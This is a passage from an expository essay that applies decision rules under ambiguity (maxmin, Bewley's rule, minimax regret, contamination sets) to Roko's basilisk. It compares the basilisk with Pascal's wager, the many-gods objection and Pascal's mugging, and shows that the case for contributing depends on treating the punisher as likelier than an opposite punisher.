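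One person can use both Bewley's rule and maxmin. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), Gilboa and colleagues apply both rules to the same set of distributions and the same utility function. They call a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every distribution, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. The first standard is much stricter, and someone who says it is rational to guard against the worst case may mean only the second.

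### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

A rule can describe how people choose even if they are making a mistake. Economists have found ambiguity useful for describing behavior. *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* (Ilut and Schneider, 2022) reviews work in macroeconomics and finance in which ambiguity leads people to act cautiously and investors to demand extra returns. The basilisk argument is about what a person ought to do, so it requires a rule that is rational to follow.

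Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, borrows a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves, by which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains the problem to her without adding new information. People who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone are usually embarrassed when they see why that is impossible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should also be embarrassed by Ellsberg's choices once they see where these lead over several steps.

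Their main example is about sunk costs. In terms of Ellsberg's urn, suppose a person may pay a fee for a side prize of $100 if the ball is yellow. She will then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, she can bet on red or black. If she doesn't pay, planning her bet is the same as choosing between red and black, so she plans to bet on red. If she pays, it is the same as choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so she plans to bet on black. Suppose she pays and learns that the ball isn't yellow, so she has lost both the fee and the side prize. If she keeps to her plan, she bets on black only because she paid the fee. If she abandons it, she reverses her own earlier preference, which matters for pre-commitment (see "Commit now or decide later?"). Ambiguity-averse people may also prefer not to receive free information.

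Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment as a sensible habit misapplied. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may well have rigged them, so it's sensible to decline, and people respond the same way to an urn that nobody is manipulating. On this view, caution is still reasonable when another agent can influence the odds, and a punisher that reacts to what it predicts people will do looks more like that case than like an urn.

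The critique covers maxmin, smooth ambiguity and variational preferences, but the 2008 draft explicitly excludes Bewley's rule and minimax regret. In a *Rejoinder* (2009) to their critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded that Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler had exposed a real weakness in the standard approach. That approach has no standard for what makes a belief reasonable and no method for forming one, so a person can obey all of Savage's axioms with a probability she made up.

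Nehring replied in the same issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. He agreed that nobody had shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity, but he was less concerned about the problems ambiguity aversion causes over time. If ambiguity aversion is rational, he wrote, people may have to live with those problems. He proposed that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, which means avoiding arbitrary choices and giving due weight to every reasonable distribution.

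His illustration is Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live religiously because the possible reward is so great. In Nehring's version, all payoffs are finite and many jealous gods are possible, each demanding exclusive loyalty:

| | The god of this faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live by one faith | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

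A believer who knows nothing about which god exists, if any, may prefer each faith to a secular life, and alpha-maxmin ranks them that way for most values of α. But he has no reason to prefer one faith to another, so he might as well choose at random. If there are m faiths and one of the gods exists, a random choice has an expected utility of −11 + 20/m. With more than 20 faiths, this is below the secular person's −10. He also does worse than a secular person if there is no god, so choosing at random is worse whatever the truth is. Nehring concludes that picking a particular faith is irrational too, since doing so means treating one god as likelier than the others for no reason.

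The argument depends on the other faiths being available. If a government bans all but one, the symmetry disappears, and a different answer may be right. Nehring accepts this dependence on the menu, which minimax regret also has, although it would be a defect under most theories of choice. He argues that a robust choice is the one with the most even support among the available options, which doesn't make it the best option in every comparison.

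Nehring had also worked out a rule under which a person who can't rank two options chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. This rule can be applied to a wager with only one god, where a religious life is worth +9 if he exists and −1 if he doesn't, and a secular life is worth −10 if he exists and 0 if he doesn't. Faith has the higher expected utility if the probability of God is above 5 per cent. If the believer's set runs from 0 to 20 per cent, under maxmin he chooses the religious life, because its worst case is −1 and the secular life's is −2.

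Under Nehring's rule, the believer tosses a coin as long as his set of probabilities includes values above and below 5 per cent. The stakes are enough to make him choose faith only if his lower probability that God exists is at least 5 per cent.

Someone who rejects worst-case reasoning therefore doesn't have to go back to a single probability. Nehring expects his own rule to prove too simple to be the final one. He regards ambiguity aversion as "semi-rational", the response that remains if one insists that adding options must never change the choice between the existing ones.

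Empirical results can also support cautious rules. Bariletto and colleagues based a method for training statistical models on smooth ambiguity, and report that it did well on accuracy and stability in simulations and on real data. This kind of support requires data for comparing methods, and there is none for many of the decisions where people want such rules.

Climate policy is one of these. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) collects twenty published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The distributions differ considerably, though all come from respectable research groups. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the underlying models share data and physics and so aren't independent. Models that link climate to the economy are also hard to weight by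 past accuracy, because they have almost no track record. The world has warmed only a little since industrialization, and reproducing the last century's economic growth wouldn't show that a model can predict the next century's.

Heal and Millner conclude that reducing all this to one distribution requires largely arbitrary judgments, and that rules using several distributions may be a more honest way to represent what people know. This is a good argument for using an ambiguity set, but not for maxmin in particular, since Bewley's rule and alpha-maxmin use the same sets. The argument is also harder to apply to a punisher. A climate economist can begin with twenty distributions, each based on data and a physical model. Nobody has a comparable list for superintelligences, so anyone constructing an ambiguity set for the basilisk must set its limits largely by their own judgment.

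## For which ambiguity sets does contributing come out ahead?

People have to set the limits of an ambiguity set for the basilisk largely by judgment, so it helps to know which sets favor contributing under each rule and how much a small change in the set can alter the answer. A small model can show both. It is a reconstruction of the claim about ambiguity, and the missing companion paper's own argument may use different states and payoffs.

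### The model

The model has three states of the world. The first has no punisher, the second has a punisher that harms people who did not contribute, and the third has a punisher that harms people who did. Contributing costs c in every state, and either punisher imposes a loss of L on the people it targets.

| | No punisher | Punisher | Opposite punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −c | −c | −c − L |
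| Refuse | 0 | −L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the punisher and q the probability of the opposite punisher. The expected utilities are:

- Contribute: −c − qL
- Refuse: −pL

For a person with a single probability distribution, contributing is therefore better exactly when

p − q > c/L.

Suppose that c is 1 and L is 1,000,000, as in all the examples below unless stated otherwise. For contributing to come out ahead, the punisher's probability must then exceed the opposite punisher's by more than 1 in a million.

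The model assumes that contributing protects a person completely from the punisher, which favors the basilisk argument. It also assumes that the two punishments are finite and equally bad. Adding a fourth state with both punishers would make no difference, because she would lose L there whatever she did, and p and q would become the total probabilities of meeting each one.

The model keeps the standard assumption that her choice does not affect the probabilities, which Troffaes (2018) calls "act-state independence" in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. "Would a future agent punish, and should one commit to refusing?" covers punishers that react to people's policies.

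### Leaving out the opposite punisher

Most versions of the basilisk argument mention only one kind of punisher, which amounts to setting q at zero. Contributing then costs c for certain. Refusing has an expected utility of −pL, which is lowest under the distribution that makes the punisher most likely. Under maxmin, contributing wins exactly when

max p > c/L,

where max p is the upper probability of a punisher.

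Maxmin is the natural rule to try first because the claim is about a "precautionary" commitment. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) identifies the precautionary principle with maxmin over a set of probabilities and contrasts it with Bewley's rule, which requires unanimity among the distributions.

Many sets meet the condition. If a person puts the chance of a punisher anywhere from zero to 1 in 10, the worst case is −100,000 for refusing and −1 for contributing. With an epsilon-contamination set, she should contribute if ε is more than 1 in a million, even if her best guess is that there is certainly no punisher. Few people would claim to be sure enough of their views about superintelligence to set ε lower than that.

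So a theorem of the kind that the companion paper is supposed to contain does exist, and its proof takes two lines. But the result comes from the list of states, which includes one where refusing is disastrous and none where contributing is. A rule based only on worst cases will therefore favor contributing unless the disaster is almost impossible.

Even here, other rules require a higher chance of a punisher before they favor contributing. Suppose that chance ranges from zero to u. Alpha-maxmin, which puts a weight of α on the worst case, favors contributing if αu exceeds c/L. Minimax regret favors it if u exceeds 2c/L. For example, if c is 1 unit, L is 1 million units and u is 1.5 in a million, the maximum expected regret is 0.5 units for refusing and 1 unit for contributing, so minimax regret favors refusing, while maxmin favors contributing.

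Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, object that ambiguity sets draw a sharp line between the distributions a person considers possible and those she doesn't. The objection has some force here because, under maxmin, a person whose upper probability is 1.1 in a million contributes and one with 0.9 in a million refuses, though neither could justify her figure over the other's.

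Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its expected regret by that weight. Suppose a person gives a weight of 1 to the distribution with no punisher, and a weight of w to one where the chance of a punisher is 1 in 10. The largest weighted regret is about 100,000w for refusing and 1 for contributing, so she contributes only if w is more than about 1 in 100,000. She can therefore include the alarming distribution without it automatically determining her choice. But she has no more evidence for choosing w than she had for choosing p.

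### Putting the opposite punisher back

With all three states in the model, contributing also has a disastrous worst case, −c − L max q. The worst case of refusing is still −L max p. Under maxmin, contributing wins exactly when

max p − max q > c/L.

The two maxima can come from different distributions. Bariletto and colleagues compare maxmin to a game against a malignant opponent who moves after the person chooses. If she contributes, the opponent picks the distribution that makes the opposite punisher most likely, and if she refuses, the one that makes the punisher most likely. Whether contributing comes out ahead depends on how much harm the opponent can do in each case.

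A person in complete ignorance uses the set of all distributions. The upper probability of each punisher is then 1, so the worst case is −1,000,001 if she contributes and −1,000,000 if she refuses. Refusing is better by c because the worst punishment is equally bad either way. The most ambiguous set therefore favors refusing, even though it might seem to call for the most precaution.

Refusing also wins under any set that stays the same when the two punishers trade places. Individual distributions in the set can still treat one punisher as more likely than the other. For example, the set may contain a distribution with a 1 in 10 chance of a punisher and no chance of an opposite punisher, provided that it also contains the reverse. The two upper probabilities are then equal, so their difference is zero and refusing wins by c. The result extends to the smooth and variational rules if their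 weights or penalties also stay the same under this swap, because the two options then face the same prospects except that contributing costs c more.

Contributing wins for many other sets. If the chance of a punisher could be as high as 1 in 10 and the chance of an opposite punisher is at most 1 in 20, the worst case is −100,000 for refusing and −50,001 for contributing, so contributing is better by 49,999. Infinitely many sets favor contributing, and the class is still broad in that sense.

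But each of these sets has a mirror image, which gives the opposite punisher the probabilities that the original gave the punisher. If contributing beats refusing by some margin under the original set, refusing beats contributing by that margin plus 2c under the mirror image. In the example just given, refusing would win by 50,001. So if contributing is rational for a broad class of ambiguity sets, refusing is too. To justify contributing, a person has to show that her own set is one that favors it, which means giving a reason why the punisher could be more probable than its opposite. The section "Opposite punishers, tiny probabilities and vast penalties" covers the reasons that have been proposed.

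### A best guess that might be worthless

Suppose a person thinks she has reason to give the punisher a higher probability than the opposite punisher, and her best guesses are b and a respectively. She also allows a chance ε that this guess is worthless, so she uses an epsilon-contamination set, which mixes the guess with an arbitrary distribution Q.

The punisher is most likely if Q gives it a probability of 1, and the same goes for the opposite punisher. The upper probabilities are therefore:

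- max p = (1 − ε)b + ε
- max q = (1 − ε)a + ε

Subtracting one from the other removes the separate ε, and contributing wins under maxmin exactly when

L(1 − ε)(b − a) > c.

As ε grows, the left side shrinks and the right side stays the same. More ambiguity therefore weakens the case for contributing, whereas it strengthened it in the model without an opposite punisher. The chance that the guess is worthless adds equally to the fear of each punisher, so it cancels out. It also reduces the weight of the guess, which was the only reason to contribute.

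Let b be 3 in a million and a be 1 in a million. The worst cases are then as follows:

| ε | Contribute | Refuse | Advantage of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −100,001.9 | −100,002.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −500,001.5 | −500,001.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −600,001.4 | −600,001.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1,000,001 | −1,000,000 | −1 |

Contributing comes out ahead until ε reaches 0.5, and refusing does above that. At an ε of 0.1, both options have an expected loss of about 100,000, with the loss from contributing lower by 0.8. If the model had no opposite punisher, the difference would be 100,001.7 for the same best guess and ε.

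A reasonable value for ε is hard to determine. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) uses the same kind of set to explain the predictions of machine-learning models trained on little data, and there ε falls as the number of training examples rises. We have no examples of punishers, so no data will bring ε down, though this doesn't prove that it is above 0.5. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the set contains exactly those distributions that give every event at least 1 − ε times its probability under the best guess. A person with an ε of 0.1 is thus claiming that her guess for the opposite punisher, 1 in a million, is no more than a tenth too high. She has little basis for such a precise claim, because nobody has ever seen such an agent.

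A defender of the basilisk could strengthen the case for contributing by making L much larger, but only if b is larger than a. If L is a billion and nothing else changes, contributing wins until ε reaches 0.9995. If a is larger than b, refusing wins by more as L grows, and if they are equal, refusing wins by c for any finite L.

### Other kinds of ambiguity

More ambiguity doesn't always count against contributing. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019), in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, study a family of models that all start from a base distribution and change its probabilities in a simple way. For the members of the family that matter here, the upper probability of an event is

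s × (base probability) + t,

up to a maximum of 1. Contamination sets have an s of 1 − ε and a t of ε. Since t is the same for both punishers, it cancels under maxmin as long as neither upper probability has reached 1, and contributing wins exactly when Ls(b − a) > c. The effect of ambiguity therefore depends on whether it lowers or raises s.

For sets based on total variation distance, with a limit of ε, the upper probabilities of the punisher and the opposite punisher both rise by ε, so s stays at 1. With the numbers above, contributing comes out ahead by 1 unit whether ε is 0.001 or 0.9. Refusing comes out ahead only when ε is within about 2 in a million of 1, because by then the punisher's upper probability has reached its maximum and the opposite punisher's is almost as high.

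In the pari-mutuel model, which comes from betting on horses, ambiguity raises s and t is zero. A bookmaker who believes that a horse has a certain chance of winning charges more than that chance is worth to make a profit, so the upper probability of every event is its base probability times 1 + δ. A person might use this model if she suspected that any of her probabilities could be too low by a factor of up to ten, which makes δ equal to 9. Her upper probabilities are then 30 in a million for the punisher and 10 in a million for its opposite, and contributing comes out ahead by 19.

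This kind of ambiguity can even justify contributing when the point estimates alone would not. Suppose that b is only 1.5 in a million and a is still 1 in a million. Someone who fully trusts these figures should refuse, because the difference is worth 0.5 and contributing costs 1. If she suspects that each figure could be ten times too low, the difference between the upper probabilities is worth 5, and under maxmin she should contribute.

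A defender of the claim about ambiguity would do best to start with the pari-mutuel model. Its weakness is that it preserves the ratio between the two upper probabilities however large δ becomes, until they approach 1. Someone who thinks her figures could be off by a factor of ten must still trust that the upper probability for one punisher is three times that for the other. Contamination is the better model for someone who suspects that her whole way of thinking about future agents is mistaken. Corsato and colleagues mention a related drawback for bookmakers. Under the pari-mutuel model, the price of a very unlikely event falls almost to zero, which may not cover the fixed costs of taking the bet. A positive t sets a minimum price, which in the basilisk model is the same for both punishers.

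### Do other rules agree with maxmin?

Rules for choosing under ambiguity often disagree. Gulko and Leung give a table of four acts and two states in which four rules each pick a different act. For contamination sets in the basilisk model, though, alpha-maxmin and minimax regret lead to the same condition as maxmin.

For alpha-maxmin, the best case for each option is the one where Q gives no weight to the punisher that would harm her:

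- Contribute: −c − L(1 − ε)a
- Refuse: −L(1 − ε)b

Contributing is ahead by L(1 − ε)(b − a) − c in both the best case and the worst case. Any weighted average of the two is the same amount, so α makes no difference, and an optimist and a pessimist with the same ambiguity set will make the same choice.

Under minimax regret, refusing is most regrettable if Q makes the punisher certain, and contributing is most regrettable if Q makes the opposite punisher certain. The largest regrets are:

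- Refuse: L(1 − ε)(b − a) + Lε − c
- Contribute: c − L(1 − ε)(b − a) + Lε

Contributing has the smaller maximum regret exactly when L(1 − ε)(b − a) > c. When ε is 0.1, for example, the maximum regret is 100,000.8 for refusing and 99,999.2 for contributing.

This calculation defines regret over distributions, which *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) calls the "ex ante" approach. Halpern and Leung instead define regret over states and then take the expectation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) argues for the ex ante approach because it isolates the regret of not knowing the true distribution, whereas this "ex post" regret compares a decision with one made under perfect information. The choice matters a little here because ex post regret gives the stricter condition L(1 − ε)(b − a) > c(1 + ε), and the switch from contributing to refusing then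 comes at an ε of 1/3.

The rules agree only for contamination sets. With the total variation sets above, alpha-maxmin favors contributing only if α is more than 1/2. Minimax regret ranks the two options equally, because both have a maximum regret of 100,002 when ε is 0.1.

Bewley's rule gives a quite different result, because it favors whatever the person is already doing. Someone who is now refusing will contribute only if contributing is better even when Q makes the opposite punisher certain, that is, if

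L[(1 − ε)(b − a) − ε] > c.

With the numbers above, ε has to be below 1 in 1,000,002. Raising L hardly helps, because ε has to be below about 2 in a million however large L is. But someone who is already contributing has no reason to stop, because contributing is better on her own best guess, which is in the set. Under Bewley's rule, then, the argument might keep a believer contributing but could hardly persuade anyone to start.

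Troffaes discusses another cautious standard, E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Once ε is above about 1 in a million, both contributing and refusing meet this standard. He points out that under such rules a person with less information has more permissible options, whereas maxmin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. In the basilisk model, maxmin under complete ignorance favors refusing by only 1 unit when the possible losses are a million, so its selection doesn't indicate much confidence.

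### Tossing a coin

Maxmin is also awkward for any commitment because a person may do better by tossing a coin than by choosing either option outright, as with bets on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose she contributes on heads and refuses on tails, and each punisher cares only about what she ends up doing. She then has an even chance of escaping punishment, whichever punisher exists. With an ε of 0.1, the worst case of tossing a fair coin is −50,002.3, about half as bad as the worst case of either contributing or refusing.

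If coin tosses are allowed, contributing outright is the best choice under maxmin only when L[(1 − ε)(b − a) − ε] > c, which is also the condition for Bewley's rule to favor it. So for nearly every value of ε, maxmin, the main rule supporting precautionary commitment, recommends committing to neither policy.

This conclusion can be avoided, because the coin helps only if it lands after the facts about the punishers are settled and the person values it by its average result in each state. A punisher might also treat the decision to toss a coin as a refusal. But a theorem about commitment would need either an explicit assumption that rules out coin tosses or an argument for why they don't work.

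### Unequal and infinite penalties

The two penalties have been exactly equal so far, and much depends on this. Let K be the loss that the punisher imposes and M the loss that the opposite punisher imposes. For a contamination set, contributing wins under maxmin exactly when

(1 − ε)(bK − aM) + ε(K − M) > c.

The second term was zero when the penalties were equal. When they differ, it grows with ε, and even a slight difference between K and M can outweigh everything else. Suppose that both hypothetical penalties start at 1,000,000. Raising M to 1,000,010, a change of one part in 100,000, makes refusing win by 0.2 at an ε of 0.1, where contributing had won by 0.8. Lowering M to 999,990 instead makes contributing win by 5.8 at an ε of 0.6, where it had lost.

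More ambiguity therefore strengthens the case for contributing if the punisher is the crueler of the two by a large enough margin, and otherwise weakens it. Under complete ignorance, contributing is better whenever K exceeds M by more than c, regardless of the probabilities. The rules can also now give different results, because alpha-maxmin multiplies the second term by α and minimax regret multiplies it by 1/2. An optimist and a pessimist with the same ambiguity set may therefore choose differently.

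An infinite penalty removes these difficulties only if the opposite punisher is left out, in which case any finite loss from contributing is trivial by comparison. If both punishers have a positive upper probability, both options have a worst case of minus infinity, and the advantage of contributing is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Calling the result a tie would not help much, because it would remain a tie even if the punisher were a trillion times as likely as its opposite.

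Even without the opposite punisher, expected utility can't favor contributing if the punishment is infinite. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) describes a similar problem with Pascal's wager. If belief in God has a chance of an infinite reward, then so does tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, and the expected utility is infinite however heavily the coin is biased against belief. Since almost anything a person does has some chance of ending in belief, nearly every act is equally good. In the basilisk case, any attempt to contribute has some chance of failing, so every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and trying hard is no better than not trying.

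*Surreal Decisions* proposes replacing ordinary infinity with surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities but keep the usual rules of arithmetic. Half of an infinite surreal number is smaller than the whole, and the number minus itself is zero. With an infinite surreal L, the condition max p − max q > c/L makes sense again. The right side is now smaller than any ordinary positive number, so contributing wins at any finite cost if the punisher's upper probability is higher than its opposite's by any ordinary amount. If the two are equal, refusing still wins by c, so a person still needs a reason to give the punisher a higher upper probability than its opposite.

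### Results by set and rule

The table gives the results for finite, equal penalties and no coin tosses, with c = 1 and L = 1,000,000. Any base distribution gives the punisher a probability of 3 in a million and its opposite 1 in a million. The last column is for someone who currently refuses to contribute.

| Ambiguity set | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin | Minimax regret (ex ante) | Bewley's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
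| Opposite punisher left out, punisher from 0 to 1 in 10 | Contribute | Contribute if α is above 1 in 100,000 | Contribute | Keep refusing |
| Base distribution alone | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute | Keep refusing |
| Contamination, ε = 0.6 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Keep refusing |
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | Contribute | Contribute if α is above 1/2 | Indifferent | Keep refusing |
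| Pari-mutuel, δ = 9 | Contribute | Contribute if α is above 1/20 | Contribute | Keep refusing |
| Any set that stays the same when the punishers trade places | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Keep refusing |
| All distributions | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Keep refusing |

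## Opposite punishers, tiny probabilities and vast penalties

In the model, a person who includes the opposite punisher needs a reason to set its upper probability below the punisher's. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether anyone has such a reason in the case of gods, and much of that dispute also applies to the basilisk argument.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

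Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even someone who thinks God probably doesn't exist should try to believe in him. Belief requires a finite sacrifice, and salvation has infinite value. If the probability that God exists is above zero, belief has infinite expected utility, while unbelief has only finite expected utility. The many-gods objection, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, is that the wager begs the question because Pascal considers only one god.

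Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, traces the objection to Denis Diderot, who remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Adding a god who saves only Muslims makes Islam as good a bet as Christianity, but unbelief is still a worse bet than either. Unbelief becomes as good a bet only if the list also includes a god who saves skeptics and annihilates believers. Michael Martin went further in 1983 with a "perverse master", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* describe as a god who might punish people for wagering on him and reward those who don't. The opposite punisher applies the same idea to AI.

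Some critics think that any positive probability for a skeptic-favoring god defeats the wager, since all the options then have infinite expected utility. Duncan disagrees, because infinite utilities hide even huge differences in probability, as they did with the two punishers. He therefore replaces infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number H. Christian belief then beats unbelief exactly when

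p(Christian-favoring god) − p(skeptic-favoring god) > f/H,

where f is a modest number that depends on the worldly costs and benefits of belief. The condition has the same form as p − q > c/L in the basilisk model. As H is enormous, almost any lead in probability is enough.

Duncan's own objection is that nobody can tell which god is more probable. Scripture is weak evidence, but it favors the Christian god a little. But a morally perfect god would hardly withhold salvation from people because of innocent beliefs. Duncan thinks this reduces the probability of each god to well below 1 per cent, but reduces it slightly less for the skeptic-favoring god, who at least rewards people for respecting a lack of evidence. To tell which of these slight advantages is larger, a person would have to detect differences of perhaps a thousandth of a percentage point, and Duncan doubts that anyone can.

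Little of this evidence carries over to the basilisk. No scripture describes a punishing AI, and most versions of the hypothesis don't require the AI to be good. The moral objection does apply to Roko's original version, in which the AI was supposed to share humanity's values. Otherwise, a comparison of the two punishers has to rest on what kinds of AI people are likely to build and what goals those systems would have.

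### Who would punish a contributor?

An AI that cared about human survival, which is not an exotic goal, might blame people who rushed its development for gambling with everyone's lives. Roko's original AI would punish a person who speeds up AI and ignores safety, while the popular basilisk would spare them, so the two are already opposite punishers for that person.

Another AI might punish people for yielding to threats, since agents in general have reason to dislike a world where threats work. But an AI that wants to discourage threats might prefer to target the blackmailer. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes a rule that Yudkowsky proposed for dealing with agents that threaten others with the reverse of what those others want. The rule is to destroy such agents without using the same method on them. An AI that followed it would probably not torture the blackmailer's victims.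 This helps the basilisk's defender somewhat, because the opposite punisher's penalty may then be milder than the basilisk's.

Rivalry is the most natural motive. Several projects could build the first superintelligence, and helping one reduces the others' chances. Suppose that ten projects are equally likely to succeed, that a person can help only one, and that whichever AI emerges will punish everyone who did not help its own project. Let L be the loss for bystanders and L + M the loss for people who helped a competitor. A bystander is certain to lose L. A contributor escapes in one case out of ten, so her expected loss is 0.9(L + M), plus the cost of contributing. Even if contributing is free, she should help nobody if M is more than a ninth of L. Nehring's believer was in a similar position when he had to choose at random among more than 20 faiths.

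*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post that takes the threat seriously, answers a version of this objection. It argues that timeless decision theory is good at solving coordination problems, so AIs capable of competing acausally could also cooperate and would gain more that way. That may be right, but it leaves open what they would agree on. They might agree to punish everyone who helped none of them, or to threaten nobody.

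The case for contributing under maxmin can fail even without an AI that singles out contributors. A commenter under the same post points out that some possible futures contain torture simply because a powerful agent is hostile, with no acausal bargaining involved. Suppose a person's best guess gives every such agent a probability of zero, but she allows a 1 in 10 chance that this guess is worthless. With the usual payoffs and only the punisher in the model, she contributes. If the model also includes a hostile AI that would impose the same loss on everyone, the worst case is −100,001 for contributing and −100,000 for refusing. Refusing then wins, because contributing protects her from one disaster while another, equally bad, remains just as possible.

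### Does rational agency break the symmetry?

The Basilisk Center accepts that Pascal's wager has a problem with many gods, but says that the basilisk avoids it because the argument rests on "decision-theoretic reasoning about rational agency". On the Center's account, a superintelligence is no supernatural being. It is what results when AI systems keep improving themselves. (The same web page also presents the hypothesis as "Pascal's Wager for the age of recursive intelligence".)

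The reply is stronger than this brief statement suggests. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that exists, and that exists early. AIs with very different goals would therefore benefit if people had helped to create them, and they might get that help by adopting a policy of punishing people who refuse. The opposite punisher, an AI that punishes its own creators, needs a much stranger goal, such as not wanting to exist. Many people have also heard of the punisher, which matters because a threat influences only those who know about it.

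Two LessWrong discussions add to this case. In *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a commenter objects that developers won't pick an AI at random from all possible minds, so anyone who uses the many-gods objection needs to consider which AIs are likely. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that a basilisk would come from the same planet as the people it threatens, perhaps within decades, and would have causal links to them. The many gods of theology have no comparable connection to the evidence.

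These are good reasons to give less weight to an AI that hates having been created. They are much weaker reasons to discount rival AIs, because a rival would punish a competitor's helpers out of the same wish to exist. The argument also assumes that punishing people would serve the AI's goals, a question discussed in "Would a future agent punish, and should one commit to refusing?". Finally, the Center "takes no position on the likelihood" of the scenario, yet its answer to the many-gods objection works only if the punisher is more likely than its opposite.

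Some evidence could support unequal weights. If one project had an even chance of building the first superintelligence, a contributor to it would have an expected loss of 0.5(L + M) in the example above, and M could be almost as large as L before bystanders did better. Evidence that developers were building systems inclined to carry out threats would also matter, particularly if those systems had shown whom they blame. But a person would need to know the habits of agents far more capable than any yet studied, and observations of weaker systems would bear on this only if the habits persisted as the systems improved.

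### From best estimates to upper probabilities

Suppose the argument from rational agency succeeds, and a person estimates the punisher's probability at 3 in a million and the opposite punisher's at 1 in a million. If those are her only probabilities, they settle whether she should pre-commit. Under maxmin with an ambiguity set, the choice depends on the highest probability the set allows for each punisher, and the punisher with the higher estimate may not have the higher maximum.

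She may have thought a lot about the punisher and very little about its opposite. Her probability might then range from zero to 1 in 100,000 for the punisher and from zero to 1 in 10,000 for the opposite punisher. With the usual payoffs, the worst case is −10 for refusing and −101 for contributing. Her best estimates favor contributing, but maxmin favors refusing because she knows less about the opposite punisher.

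The contamination and total variation sets discussed earlier hide this possibility. Both widen every estimate by the same rule, so someone who uses them assumes she is equally ignorant about the two agents. The argument from rational agency doesn't justify that assumption. It explains why a punisher might exist, which raises the estimate for that agent, but a defender of contributing under maxmin also has to rule out distributions in which opposite punishers are common.

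Duncan's conclusion that nobody can rank the two gods would correspond to an ambiguity set whose members differ in how they rank them. Under Bewley's rule, that difference is a reason to carry on as before when the stakes are large enough. Under maxmin, it doesn't settle the choice, because one god may still have a higher upper probability than the other.

### Pascal's mugging

Even someone who has good reason to think the punisher is more likely than its opposite may consider both probabilities too small to matter. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal declines because the man is surely lying. The mugger raises his offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days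 of life. For any probability above zero that Pascal assigns to the promise, some finite reward makes the expected value of paying positive. Pascal therefore hands over the wallet, and others could rob him the same way every day.

Every number here is finite, so the wager's problems with infinity don't arise. One reply is that a promise becomes less credible as it grows. If the chance of receiving N happy days falls faster than 1/N, increasing the promise can't make the offer worth accepting. But that depends on the evidence, and it may not hold for every threat. A punisher that wanted to frighten people would choose a severe penalty, so a threat's severity doesn't obviously make it less credible.

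*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* rejects the comparison with the mugging because the basilisk is far more likely than a mugger with magic powers. A commenter replies that extreme suffering outweighs everything else only if it is also likely enough. Which of them is right depends on the basilisk's probability. Roko's own estimate of 1 in 500 is at least as high as many risks people insure against, but at 1 in a trillion the basilisk would be a typical mugging.

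Under maxmin, the relevant number is the upper probability, which may not be tiny. With a contamination set, it is never below ε. A person whose ε is 0.1 keeps her wallet when Bostrom's mugger makes promises, because in the worst case he is lying. But suppose he threatens to kill a vast number of people unless she pays, as he does in one of Yudkowsky's versions. If her model includes no other disaster, the worst case is now that he means it, so she pays. The basilisk is also a threat, so maxmin leaves her exposed to it in the same way.

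### Follow tiny probabilities or ignore them?

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that it is worth accepting a certain loss to avoid a sufficiently bad outcome, or to pursue a sufficiently good one, however improbable that outcome is. The main argument for it proceeds by small steps. Most people would think a 99 per cent chance of a loss ten times as large is worse than a certain loss. Reducing the probability by another hundredth of its value and multiplying the loss by ten again also seems to make things worse. After 1,375 such steps, the probability is just under 1 in a million and the loss is 10^1375 times the original. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the final prospect is worse than the original certain loss.

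To reject the conclusion, a person must reject transitivity or one of the steps. If she rejects a step no matter how much the loss increases, she must accept that there is some probability at which a reduction of one hundredth outweighs any increase in severity. This is hard to believe of any particular probability, but the conclusion is hard to believe as well. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, cites a calculation in which Bostrom supposes that the future could hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point has a higher expected value than saving a billion people. Tarsney thinks it is rational to choose the tiny chance, but not required.

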